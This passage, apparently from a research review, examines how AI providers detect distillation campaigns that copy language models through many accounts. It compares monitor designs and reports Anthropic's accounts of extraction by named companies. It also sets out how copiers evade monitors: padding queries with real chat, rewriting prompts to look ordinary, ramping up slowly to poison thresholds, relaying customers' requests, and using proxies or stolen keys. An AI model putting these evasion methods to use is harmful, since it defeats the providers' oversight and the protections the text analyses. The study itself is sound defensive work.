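"Ordinary traffic" means different things in the two papers. Liu and colleagues split each collection of ordinary queries at random, using 80 percent as the reference and 20 percent for testing, so any trend, deadline or unusually busy user affects both parts about equally. Khilar tested each week against earlier weeks, so interests had time to change, and the number of active accounts changed too.

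Real queries also come in clumps. Suppose a tenth of all queries are about cooking. In a random sample of 1,500 queries, the share about cooking has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. If the 1,500 queries instead come from 50 people who each ask about a single subject, the standard deviation is 4.2 points. A threshold based on random samples would flag many such windows as abnormal.

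Khilar's thresholds came from whole weeks, which allowed for clumping, but they used only the eight preceding weeks. If a score depends mainly on the week, the 99th percentile of eight weeks' windows is close to the score of the highest week. A ninth week then has a one-in-nine chance, or 11 percent, of exceeding it even if the traffic hasn't changed. This could account for most of the 11.6 percent. The two-scale score had only 0.7 percent false alarms under the same procedure. Khilar attributes this to the score being a ratio computed within one group, so that changes in population size or overall interests largely cancel.

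The MMD still provided useful evidence in these tests. With a threshold chosen afterwards to give exactly 1 percent false alarms, it caught 58 percent of the mathematics campaigns, compared with 80 percent for the two-scale score. No provider could set that threshold in advance, so these rates show how informative the scores are but are a poor guide to how well a working detector would perform.

### The benign-coordination barrier

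A monitor that looks for groups will always find some benign coordination, Khilar's term for the resemblance among unrelated ordinary accounts that share, say, a deadline or a template. He defines a barrier as the score that the most distinctive ordinary group stays below in all but a share $\alpha$ of weeks. For a monitor with score $\psi$ and a population of $A$ accounts, it is

$$B_\alpha(A)=\text{the }(1-\alpha)\text{ quantile of }\max_{G\ \text{ordinary}}\psi(G).$$

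The monitor detects a campaign with score $\psi_c$ exactly when $\psi_c>B_\alpha(A)$.

As Khilar admits, this result nearly restates what a threshold is, but it is useful because a provider can measure the barrier without having seen a campaign. The result depends on the chosen score, whereas the $\alpha/\pi$ bound for imitated groups applies to every detector. A better score can lower the barrier relative to the campaign, as hollowing did for padded campaigns.

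A single tight group of ordinary accounts can be enough to hide a campaign. In a controlled study with an image classifier, Khilar simulated 100 accounts, 20 of them part of a campaign of 10,000 queries. The geometric tests caught every campaign when the ordinary users had no tight groups, but none when each window contained one group of ten ordinary accounts that sent half their queries to a narrow region. On Khilar's measure of concentration, these groups scored 83 to 159, while the campaigns scored 26 to 30.

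To measure coordination in real traffic, he divided the strength of the top pattern in the hollowed matrix by its strength after shuffling queries among accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean no more agreement than chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the untouched weeks, nearly doubling within one public log in less than a year. (With the second encoder it was 3.06.) A provider that measured the ratio only once could soon be relying on an outdated figure.

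### Alarms from benchmark runs

Companies choosing a language model often send it a standard set of test problems. Khilar simulated this with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, divided among 3 or 10 ordinary accounts. The two-scale test raised an alarm in 79 to 80 percent of development weeks, about as often as it did for a distillation campaign. The untouched weeks gave similar results, except that hollowed selection raised fewer alarms with only three accounts. Runs of a broader problem set covering many school and university subjects set off the two-scale test in only 2 to 7 percent of weeks.

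Khilar designed the score because he expected distillation datasets to cover a subject without near-duplicates and ordinary groups to repeat themselves. His experiments contradicted this. Exact repeats in the campaign lowered detection only from 79 to 73 percent, and campaigns of human-written problems were easier to catch than campaigns of generated ones. He concludes that the monitor detects a coordinated shift towards a subject that is under-represented in ordinary traffic, whatever causes the shift. A classifier trained to separate dataset prompts from chat did not help, because the accounts most similar to a dataset were ordinary ones in every week.

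If benchmark runs appear in fewer than 1 percent of the past windows used to set the 99th-percentile threshold, the threshold stays where it is and most runs set off an alarm. A reviewer then has to find out whether the accounts belong to a customer who is evaluating the model. If the runs are more common, the threshold rises to their level. They then cause fewer alarms, but a distillation campaign on the same subject also becomes harder to detect.

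### Campaigns that build up slowly

Updating thresholds from recent traffic carries its own risk, because a campaign can become part of the traffic used to set them. Khilar tested campaigns that grew over the eight calibration weeks before reaching full size. On the untouched weeks, detection at full size fell from 98 to 32 percent for hollowed selection, from 89 to 0 percent for multi-outlier selection, and from 80 to 2 percent for the two-scale score with a threshold based on all earlier weeks.

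This resembles the contaminated reference pool, but it also raises the threshold. Past weeks that contain the growing campaign have high scores, and a 1 percent threshold depends only on the highest 1 percent of past scores. With 30 weeks of history and 40 windows per week, that is 12 of 1,200 windows, fewer than the 40 in a single contaminated week. Collecting a longer history therefore gives little protection.

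Khilar recommends keeping a frozen reference and a frozen set of calibration weeks alongside the moving ones, and checking how far the thresholds diverge. In the development weeks, a frozen reference raised detection of the slow campaign from 12 to 44 percent, but it also raised false alarms to 5.2 percent because ordinary users' interests had also changed. He considers this problem the most serious threat to every detector in the study, and none of his remedies restored the original performance.

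### When few of the accounts collude

In all the results from the untouched weeks, colluders were a far larger part of the population than 50 in 100,000. To approach such shares, Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks into larger populations while leaving the campaign unchanged. These detection rates use thresholds set on the test data to give 1 percent false alarms, which a provider cannot do:

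| Accounts | Colluding share | Two-scale, original matrix | Multi-outlier | Multi-outlier, half-padded campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

The version with the original matrix failed because it selected the wrong accounts. When Khilar gave it the true list of colluders, their score exceeded the threshold in every population. The threshold hardly changed as the population grew. Multi-outlier selection closed most of the gap by checking more groups.

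With thresholds a provider could set in practice, the best version of multi-outlier selection had a 5 percent false-alarm rate in populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts. It caught 53 to 100 percent of unpadded campaigns and 3 to 10 percent of padded ones. Khilar counts this as a failure and reports finding no detector that was both calibrated and powerful at colluding shares of 2.5 percent or below. A provider might accept a false alarm in 5 percent of weeks, or two or three a year. But the pooled populations combine accounts from different weeks, which don't share deadlines or trends, so they probably contain less benign coordination than real ones, and the true false-alarm rate could be higher.

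Dividing a large population into small windows does not solve the problem, because a random window of 250 accounts would usually contain none of the 50 colluders and rarely more than one. Khilar tested windows with one colluder each, and every detector failed in all 352 tests.

With 10,000 accounts, the campaign was only the fourth-strongest pattern, or the ninth when padded, because several ordinary groups agreed more strongly than the colluders did. Random noise did not hide the campaign. The colluders' average agreement with each other was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the threshold from random matrix theory for standing out from noise is 0.082. By the same formula, the threshold for 100,000 accounts would be about 0.26. How many ordinary groups with such strong agreement a real population of that size contains is unknown, because the largest real weekly population in the untouched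 data had 469 accounts.

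## Pricing what the copier gives up to stay hidden

The hardest campaign to detect in Khilar's tests consisted entirely of real users' prompts, and half of them had nothing to do with mathematics, the skill it was meant to copy. The student model may learn less from the answers to such prompts. To measure how much less, he trained small models on the same campaigns he had tested against the detectors.

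For each campaign, he assembled the prompts and answers the copier would have collected, fine-tuned a student model on them, and tested it on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. He took the answers from existing data instead of querying a live model, using the dataset's own solutions for generated problems and ChatGPT's original replies for real prompts.

### A student that already has the skill

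The first student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters and solved about a third of the problems before fine-tuning. Training on 100 generated mathematics problems raised its score by 9.8 points, and training on 900 raised it no further. Replacing half of the problems with ordinary chat prompts did not measurably reduce the gain. With 900 queries, the student gained 10.1 points when half were chat prompts and 8.6 when all were mathematics problems, but results varied by about as much as that difference between training runs.

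Padding did help the copier hide. In a separate experiment with a week's campaign of 1,641 queries, it cut the two-scale test's detection rate from 85 to 21 percent. The student gained 12.0 points with padding, compared with 11.4 without it.

A larger student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, behaved similarly on MATH-500, a harder set of problems. It gained 12.0 points from 1,000 queries and 11.6 from 4,000. Padding lowered its score by 0.6 and 2.0 points respectively, in a single training run.

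Khilar concludes that these students could already do the mathematics and learned only how to set out an answer, which he calls elicitation. A copier in this position can hide without giving anything up, and needs very few queries anyway. But the provider also loses little, at least on these benchmarks, because the solutions that produced the 9.8 points came from a published dataset, and the copier could have had the same gain without querying the provider.

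### A student that has to learn the skill

SmolLM2-360M, with 360 million parameters, solved only 14 of 400 GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, or 3.5 percent. This student kept improving as the campaign grew, and padding held it back:

| Queries | Gain, mathematics only | Gain, half padded | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 points | 3.9 points | 48% |
| 3,000 | 10.4 points | 7.6 points | 27% |
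| 10,000 | 15.9 points | 12.1 points | 24% |

The student learned no mathematics from the ordinary prompts. A padded campaign did about as well as an unpadded one of half the size, so the copier can make up the loss by sending twice as many queries. If each account must keep to an ordinary volume, the copier needs twice as many accounts or twice as much time.

Padding was also an incomplete disguise, and the copier had to give up much more to evade every detector. These are the results for 3,000 queries, with the share of untouched weeks in which hollowed selection caught each kind of campaign:

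| Campaign | Mathematics prompts | Gain | Weeks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated problems only | 3,000 | 10.4 points | 100% |
| Generated problems and real chat | 1,500 | 7.6 points | 57% |
| Real mathematics prompts and other real chat | 1,500 | 2.2 points | 4% |

The last campaign is the hardest to detect, and it lost 8.2 points, or 79 percent of the gain. Padding accounts for only 2.8 of those points, because the second campaign contained just as many mathematics prompts as the third. The other 5.4 points were lost when mathematics prompts from real users replaced the generated problems.

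One explanation is that chat users ask about different mathematics from that in the test. When Khilar kept only the real prompts that resembled GSM8K problems, he had 972 left, and a campaign built from them gained 1.1 points. However, the answers also differed, because the generated problems came with solutions written for a training set, while the real prompts came with ChatGPT's replies. A live teacher model would answer both kinds of prompt in the same way, so using real prompts may reduce the gain by less than these results suggest.

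### Writing prompts that look like users' prompts

A copier might avoid this loss by rewriting useful problems to read like ordinary messages. Khilar had a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rewrite 5,000 problems this way. A classifier shown one rewrite and one real prompt could pick out the rewrite about 97 percent of the time, and only 395 of the 5,000 rewrites passed as real.

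He then weighted the rewrites so that, as a group, they matched real mathematics prompts as closely as the classifier could measure. This campaign evaded every detector and gained 4.4 points, or 42 percent of the undisguised campaign's gain. No other campaign that evaded all the detectors gained as much. But most of the weight fell on a few rewrites, so the campaign had only as much variety as 151 different prompts.

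In another campaign, the colluding accounts imitated individual users who asked mainly about mathematics. The campaign gained 3.5 points from 1,891 queries and evaded every query-based detector, but a detector that tracked the share of such accounts caught it 58 percent of the time. A disguise can therefore lose its value when the provider measures something else. The detectors that the rewrites evaded compared topics and meanings. A provider that checked writing style might force the copier to give up more, but Khilar did not use his classifier as a detector.

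The undisguised campaign clearly taught more, but 42 percent is a rough figure. A gain of 4.4 points is only about 18 problems out of 400, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 7 points. Training with two random seeds does not remove this uncertainty, because both students were tested on the same problems.

### What the copier has learned by the first alarm

The copier keeps any answers it collected before an alarm. Khilar therefore combined the students' gains with the time each detector needed, for campaigns of 1,640 queries a week. Hollowed selection typically caught the undisguised campaign in its first week, but by then the student had gained about 8.8 points, twice what the student gained from 3,000 queries of the best hidden campaign.

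So a copier who wants only this much mathematics, and does not mind losing the accounts, would do better not to hide. Hiding makes sense if the copier needs to continue for many weeks, or if discovery would bring a lawsuit or the loss of a contract. It may also make sense against one particular detector. On the untouched weeks, the two-scale test typically did not flag the padded campaign within 16 weeks, by which time the copier would have sent about 26,000 queries, half of them useful. Hollowed selection typically flagged the same campaign in its first week, when the student had gained 5.6 points.

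These times are for a monitor that raises an alarm whenever one week's score is high enough. With no campaign, this rule produced a false alarm within 16 weeks about a quarter of the time. Under the sequential rule, which adds up evidence from week to week, the two-scale test needed three weeks to catch the undisguised campaign, and the student had gained 12.7 points by then. Khilar did not measure how long hollowed selection would take under that rule.

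The copier also has no reason to disguise its queries if no detector works, and every detector may well fail when only 50 of 100,000 accounts are colluding.

### Adapting to a known detector

Liu and colleagues also measured what it costs to evade their MMD detector. The victim in this test classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, using a standard dataset called SST-2. The copier began with MeaeQ, an extraction method that selects its queries from text derived from Wikipedia. In two adaptive versions, the copier favoured queries that looked more like the service's ordinary traffic. Detection is for windows in which 5 percent of the queries came from the copier:

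| Queries | Windows caught | Student's accuracy | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| First adaptive version | 70% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Second adaptive version | 78% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so the original student beat it by about 26 points and the adaptive students by about 17. The copier gave up about a third of the student's useful accuracy and was still easy to detect. When the copier sent 10 percent or more of the traffic, the detector caught every window in all three versions. The small drop in detection from 84 to 78 percent could be chance, since it is only three windows if this test used the paper's usual 50 per setting.

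The copier gave up too much for what it gained, but Liu and colleagues tested only two ways of adapting, on one task. They acknowledge that a stronger copier could search a larger pool of text or rewrite queries to keep them useful. Khilar's results show that a copier can give up less when evading a single detector. He cut the two-scale test's detection rate from 80 to 31 percent by choosing which generated mathematics problems to send, without any padding. Every query was still a mathematics problem, so the copier presumably lost little.

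The accuracy a copier gives up also depends on the source of its queries. Wikipedia sentences stand out among film reviews and are poorly suited to the task. A copier with a large collection of real film reviews would start with less conspicuous, more suitable queries, and might not have to give up any accuracy to look ordinary.

### The copier's own stock of data

Earlier work on classifiers found that this stock of data matters more than the method of choosing queries. In the 2023 experiments described earlier, Shafran and colleagues gave copiers different shares of the victim's own training data. The pattern they found for images also held for text, in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The victim scored 83.6 percent. A copier with a tenth of the victim's training examples scored 77.9 percent, and one with half of them scored 81.9 percent.

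They also worked out how much a copier could pay per query before it would be cheaper to have the images labelled commercially. Labelling services would have charged $2,000 to $2,400 for the 60,000 small photographs in their image test. A copier without suitable photographs could use an attack that generates artificial images, but it takes about 20 million queries, so each would have to cost less than $0.00012 to keep the total below $2,400. A copier who already had 3,000 suitable photographs could pay up to $0.80 per query.

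Copiers without suitable data also have to give up more to stay hidden, because they send more queries and more conspicuous ones. A detector that recognises off-topic queries therefore mainly hinders copiers who were already at a disadvantage.

### Would a larger student pay the same price?

Khilar's evidence that a copier gives up a lot by hiding comes from one small student, one benchmark, two seeds and recorded answers. With the larger students he tried, the copier gave up nothing. This weakens the case considerably, since anyone copying a commercial model would probably start with a student far more capable than SmolLM2-360M.

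Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, trained larger students on answers from a live teacher with 397 billion parameters. They sent it training problems from the benchmarks and rephrased versions of them, without disguise. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 43.6 to 73.4 percent, and DeepSeek-Math-7B from 23.7 to 73.2 percent. If these students had kept only 42 percent of their gains, as the student in the best hidden campaign did, their final scores would have been about 17 and 29 points lower.

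It is unclear whether a copier would have to sacrifice the student's performance to stay hidden. Diao and colleagues tested the students without showing them any worked examples, and note that this gave lower starting scores than in earlier publications. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how to answer, which a hundred examples could teach. The answer depends on whether the student lacks the skill being copied, and even a large student can lack the skills that make a leading model worth copying. To settle the question, researchers would have to choose a skill that a capable student lacks and train the student on a live teacher's answers to a disguised campaign.

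### Who has enough useful and ordinary prompts

The hidden campaigns in Khilar's tests all ran short of prompts that were both useful and ordinary. When he enlarged the least detectable campaign from 3,000 to 10,000 queries, the student's gain fell from 2.2 to 1.5 points. The copier had only 2,933 real mathematics prompts, so they made up 29 percent of the larger campaign instead of half, and the copier had to repeat some of them.

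Part of this shortage came from the experiment's design. Khilar gave the copier only the prompts from a fifth of WildChat's users, and the whole log would contain roughly five times as many mathematics prompts. However, the provider could look for exact copies of prompts from a public log. A better language model might also write more convincing imitations than the small one he used.

Some copiers would not face the shortage. A relay steadily receives real prompts from its own customers, and a company with a popular assistant has its users' past conversations. The shortage would be milder on a mathematics-tutoring service.

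A copier who wants a general assistant instead of one skill gives up nothing to stay hidden. Few of WildChat's queries were useful for mathematics, but nearly all of them could help train a model to chat, and the main detectors missed campaigns of random real prompts. GSM8K tests only mathematics, so it measures little of what a student would learn from such campaigns.

### How many answers a student needs

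A campaign is easier to hide if a student needs only a few answers. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) reports that two earlier datasets, LIMO and s1K, greatly improved students' mathematics with about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Each example contained a teacher's full reasoning as well as its final answer. Hiding is therefore easier for a copier who wants one narrow skill and can obtain the reasoning. Fifty accounts could collect 1,000 answers by sending 20 prompts each. At 30 prompts a week each, the 14 accounts posing as mathematics students in the earlier calculation would need less than three weeks.

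This advantage has two limits. First, such small datasets may mostly teach student models to use skills they already have. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the student models Li and colleagues used, solved 49.1 percent of MATH-500 before they trained it. Second, people had selected the 1,000 examples by hand. Li and colleagues found that difficult questions, which call for several different reasoning strategies, teach more per example. Ordinary users may seldom ask such questions, so the most efficient prompts could also be the most noticeable.

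Broader reasoning required larger datasets. Li and colleagues trained student models with seven and eight billion parameters on sets of 1,000 to 500,000 examples, covering subjects from engineering to law. Performance kept improving as the sets grew, even with randomly chosen examples. Diao and colleagues likewise expect copying general ability to take many more queries than copying one skill.

If randomly chosen questions work well, the copier has less need for unusual prompts that might attract attention. But the number of answers needed helps the provider. At 33 queries per account per week, 50 accounts would take almost six years to collect 500,000 answers. To finish in about 15 weeks, the copier would need 1,000 accounts.

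## Using volume, coverage and account records

Some copiers have used far more than 1,000 accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes extraction campaigns that each used thousands of accounts. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to Chinese companies that train competing models. The figures and attributions are Anthropic's own claims about its competitors.

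### Two campaigns at opposite ends of the scale

Between May and July 2026, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. That is an average of about 1.6 million a day. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million in a day.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, ran a relay. It forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Over one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. Two other campaigns fall in between:

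| Campaign | Exchanges | Days | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 1 | 3,500 | 860 |
| Alibaba, on average | 151 million | 92 | 3,500 | 470 |
| Zhipu, collecting reasoning | 770,609 | 10 | 273 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, replaying customers' sessions | 400,000 | 20 | 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying requests | 300,000 | 10 | 5,380 | 6 |

Alibaba's average is a rough estimate because Anthropic reports 3,500 accounts only for the peak and elsewhere mentions a pool of nearly 5,000. If 5,000 accounts had shared the traffic equally, each would have averaged about 330 exchanges a day.

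The ordinary accounts in Khilar's chat data sent about five queries a day. A volume limit strict enough to catch Alibaba's accounts would therefore miss Moonshot's, which were hardly busier than ordinary ones. It would also catch lawful customers, because many are companies whose software sends requests all day, and one programmer's coding agent can make hundreds of calls in an afternoon. Even in consumer chat, Khilar's test of how much traffic came from the busiest accounts raised a false alarm in 14.2 percent of windows that contained no extraction campaign, against a target of 1 percent.

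Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, for Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. This was more distinctive than the campaign's volume. Khilar states that this prompt linked the accounts, but Anthropic's report describes the prompt without explaining how the accounts were linked. Shared text alone is weak evidence of coordination, since a popular coding tool may add identical instructions to requests from thousands of unrelated users. An instruction to expose the model's reasoning every time is harder to explain as ordinary use. Templates also make campaigns easier to detect by comparing accounts. In Khilar's development weeks, the two-scale test caught 94 percent of campaigns that put mathematics problems behind a fixed template. But a copier can stop using a template more easily than it can reduce its volume.

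### What a volume limit costs the copier

If Alibaba had kept each account to 33 queries a week, it would have needed about 350,000 accounts to collect its 151 million exchanges in the same time. The largest network in Anthropic's February 2026 report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, had more than 20,000 accounts. It belonged to a proxy service, which resells access to a model through accounts it controls. At 33 queries a week each, 20,000 accounts would take more than four years to collect as many exchanges as Alibaba did.

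So a provider that enforces ordinary volumes can make the largest campaigns impractical, but smaller campaigns may be enough for the copier. Moonshot's relay forwarded about 30,000 requests a day. At that rate, it would take 17 days to match the 500,000 examples in the largest training set that Li and colleagues used, if it kept every answer. (Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least a portion.)

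### What a coverage score measures

Coverage is how much of the space of tasks or inputs a set of queries spans. The idea behind measuring it is that a copier has to explore the whole model, while an ordinary customer uses only part of it.

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) applies this to encoders, models that return an embedding of each input instead of a label. It divides the space of embeddings into buckets by locality-sensitive hashing, a method that tends to put similar inputs in the same bucket. A user's coverage is then

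$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{buckets that contain at least one of the user's queries}}{\text{all buckets}}.$$

For example, twelve random planes that each cut the space in two would make $2^{12}=4{,}096$ buckets. If a user sends $n$ queries spread evenly at random over $M$ buckets, the expected coverage is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac1M\right)^n.$$

With 4,096 buckets, 1,640 such queries cover about 33 percent of the space, whether they come from someone copying the model or from a company that sends its customers' varied questions through a single account. The score increases with volume and variety, whatever the purpose of the queries.

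Splitting the campaign among 50 accounts leaves each with about 0.8 percent coverage, similar to that of any light user. A copier who wants only one skill may have low coverage even without splitting the campaign. If all 1,640 queries were about school mathematics and fell into 40 buckets, the pooled campaign would cover less than 1 percent.

The defense in *Bucks for Buckets* adds more noise to a user's answers as their coverage grows, rather than raising an alarm. It also transforms each account's answers differently, so that a copier cannot easily combine answers from several accounts.

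Liu and colleagues tested how well coverage works for detection alone. They used the score from CAP, a 2026 defence that alters a language model's answers according to coverage, but left the answers unaltered. The score flagged 1.9 percent of ordinary traffic and 21.4 percent of extraction traffic. CAP's designers never meant it as a passive detector.

The researchers also adapted the score to windows of 1,500 queries. Flagging only windows that departed from ordinary traffic in the direction CAP assumes caught 28.6 percent of pure extraction windows, or four in 14. Flagging departures in either direction caught all of them but raised the false alarm rate from 6.6 to 12.6 percent. This suggests that in most of the 14 pairings, the extraction queries probably covered less of the space than the ordinary ones.

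The adapted score did little better than chance when extraction queries were diluted with ordinary traffic. Over three random seeds, it flagged 26.4 percent of windows in which extraction queries made up 5 percent of the traffic, compared with 16.8 percent of ordinary windows.

### Counting topics across all accounts

A provider can avoid the problem of split accounts by measuring how much traffic each topic receives, whoever sent it. Khilar's topic-volume scan sorts the week's queries into topics and looks for one whose volume is unusually high compared with recent weeks. These are its results on the 17 untouched weeks:

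| Setting | False alarms | Generated mathematics | Half padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First encoder, 64–252 accounts | 1.5% | 61% | 37% |
| Second encoder | 6.2% | 48% | 9% |
| First encoder, 260–469 accounts | 11.3% | 84% | 51% |

The scan performed fairly well in the first setting, where it caught 10 percent of the least detectable campaigns, more than any of the detectors that look for groups of accounts. But its false-alarm rate was too high in the other two settings and reached 12.8 percent on the development weeks. When Khilar set the thresholds from the full history instead of the previous eight weeks, the false-alarm rate fell to an acceptable level, but the scan caught only 3 percent of the generated mathematics campaigns.

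Detecting a campaign with the scan would be harder at a large provider. Suppose 100,000 accounts send 3.3 million queries a week, 1.48 percent of them about mathematics. A campaign of 1,640 mathematics problems would raise that share to 1.53 percent, and a school term could easily change it by more.

### Accounting for the information in each answer

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) kept a running total of how much each user had learned from the model. To measure how much a query adds to that total, the provider splits its training data among many separate models and has them vote on the answer. The more the models disagree, the more the answer reveals about the data any one of them was trained on.

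To measure agreement, they calculate how likely random noise in the vote counts is to change the winner. For a winning class with $n_{i^*}$ votes, other classes with $n_i$ votes, and noise of size $\sigma$, they use

$$\frac12\sum_{i\ne i^*}\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the lead grows. Suppose 250 models choose between two bird species and $\sigma$ is 40. A vote of 240 to 10 gives a probability of about 1 in 40,000, while a vote of 130 to 120 gives 43 percent. The second photograph therefore adds much more to the user's total.

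Before releasing an answer, the provider makes the user's computer solve a puzzle, which gets harder as the user's total rises. The computer has to find a string whose hash (a scrambled digest) begins with $k$ zeros. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. In tests with eight attacks on four image datasets, attackers' totals grew up to seven times as fast as ordinary users'. The puzzles multiplied the computation attackers needed by up to 100, but less than doubled it for ordinary users.

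This accounting has an advantage over coverage because it measures something the copier wants, so queries chosen to keep the total low also tend to teach the copier less. But the ordinary users in the tests sent randomly drawn, on-topic images, and a copier who does the same will run up the same total. Dziedzic and colleagues note that attackers with on-topic data also need the fewest queries. The provider has to know which accounts belong to the same user, because every new account starts with a total of zero. The voting method also suits models that choose among fixed classes better than models that write free text.

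### Why relays are the hard case

Volume, coverage and information totals can reveal a copier only if it asks for something that customers do not. A relay forwards real customers' queries. If the traffic from its accounts has the same joint distribution as traffic from a group of ordinary users, the $\alpha/\pi$ bound applies in full. On a large service, such a group may be present nearly every week, in which case $\pi$ is close to 1 and the detection rate can barely exceed the false-alarm rate.

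It is unclear how closely real relays meet this condition. Khilar did not simulate a relay and considers doing so the most important remaining experiment. There appears to be no published simulation of one.

Anthropic's report shows that real requests can reach a copier in several ways:

- Moonshot forwarded requests as they arrived and returned Claude's answers to the customers.
- DeepSeek looked for customers who were using certain coding tools and forwarded some of their requests. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days.
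- Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions with its own MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude. The customers never saw Claude's answers.
- SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had obtained them from services that logged their users' exchanges with Claude.

SenseTime's purchases are an extreme case because the buyer does not need to send Claude any queries. A real user asked each question and wanted the answer, and the copying began afterwards. The sale does not change any query, so even a perfect query monitor could not detect it.

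In the other cases, some differences from ordinary traffic might remain. A relay that mixes many customers' requests in one account may produce a history that makes little sense for one person. The requests that Xiaomi relayed contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. But a lawful business that builds its product on a language model also sends many people's requests from one account. If each relay account carries only one customer's requests, this difference disappears.

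Selective forwarding might also be detectable. DeepSeek's relay would have sent an unusually large share of programming work, but a real programmer's account may also contain only programming. The only evidence would then be more such accounts than expected.

Relayed text may contain signs of its origin. A customer who thinks they are using Kimi might address it by name, and a replayed session might include another model's earlier answers. But some ordinary users also switch models mid-conversation, and nobody has published how often either happens.

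A relay can also reveal itself by requesting more than its customers do. Claude returns only a summary of its reasoning, so Moonshot and DeepSeek sent further requests to recover the full version. Those requests were not natural queries, and a provider can look for them without recognising the relayed queries.

### What account records establish

Rewriting a prompt does not change the card that paid for it, so the limits on query monitoring do not apply to account records. In February, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three companies largely from such records:

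- DeepSeek's accounts, with over 150,000 exchanges, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Data attached to the requests led Anthropic to specific researchers.
- Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The campaign had over 3.4 million exchanges.
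- Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax from request data and signs of shared infrastructure, then compared their timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This is much stronger evidence than an unusual mix of topics, but it mainly shows that many accounts have one operator, and sometimes who that operator is. A shared payment card, for example, does not show that anyone is training a model on the answers.

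An account with a false identity is not necessarily being used for extraction. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so someone there might use a proxy service's fake accounts to get help with programming. One proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts carried both distillation traffic and unrelated customers' requests. Even if the provider linked all of those accounts to the proxy service, it would still have to work out which requests were part of the extraction.

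Evidence of copying has to come from elsewhere, possibly from the operator's other queries. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and monitor training runs, and Zhipu used Claude to clean reasoning it had collected for training. It is hard to tell why an account is sending only mathematics problems, but the purpose is much clearer if payment records tie it to another account that is asking for help with a distillation pipeline.

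### Combining records with query analysis

Linking accounts also reduces the evidence needed from the queries themselves. In the earlier calculation, knowing which 50 of 100,000 accounts to combine lowered the threshold from about 432 nats to 4.6.

Account records can help even when they link only some of a campaign's accounts. Khilar assumed that records had already identified 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts. He then used the hollowed matrix, which compares the directions in which accounts depart from ordinary traffic, to add the 50 accounts most similar to those 15. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, this recovered 96 to 100 percent of the colluders. Without the 15 known accounts, choosing the strongest pattern in the same matrix failed almost completely in populations of 2,500 or more.

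Khilar tested this under favourable conditions, using idealised thresholds, assuming that the provider knew the campaign's size, and again pooling accounts from different weeks. The 15 known accounts were all colluders, whereas real records may also link some innocent accounts. Even so, only 35 colluders were left to find, so at least 15 of the 50 added accounts belonged to innocent customers, who would have been banned if the provider had banned the whole group.

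A provider can also start with the queries and then check the records. If the two-scale test flags only a few accounts, their payment or network records could lead the provider to the colluders it misses. This works less well if the flagged accounts are expendable. Khilar simulated a campaign that concentrated its most distinctive queries in five accounts. The test flagged those five but none of the other 45, while hollowed selection still flagged about half of those 45.

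### Where account records fall short

Copiers can remove or disguise the links between their accounts. Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. Anthropic still found and banned the pool, and Alibaba then moved its traffic to a second one. The published cases do not show how often attempts to link accounts succeed, because they include only campaigns that Anthropic found.

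Proxy services often use API keys stolen from real companies or individuals, so the payment and identity records are genuine but identify the victim. The provider then has to notice that an established customer's traffic has started to come from somewhere new, or that the customer's usage has changed.

When several copiers use the same proxy service, linking accounts may identify the service without distinguishing between its clients. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Proxy networks also spread their traffic across third-party cloud platforms, so the relevant records may be split among several companies. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

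Collecting and sharing this information reduces ordinary users' privacy. Liu and colleagues warn that even monitoring queries raises privacy concerns unless providers limit what they collect, who can see it and how long they keep it. Adding payment, device and location data makes those safeguards more important. Khilar notes that pooling all users' queries into one statistic could leak information about those users.

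Lawful customers can also match the profile of a campaign. A company that tests language models may run the same benchmark from ten accounts, pay for them with one card and start them at the same time. A routing service, which lets people choose among many companies' models, may forward requests from thousands of people and have little information about any of those people. Anthropic thought DeepSeek spread its traffic across accounts partly for speed and reliability, and lawful businesses spread their work across machines and accounts for the same reasons.

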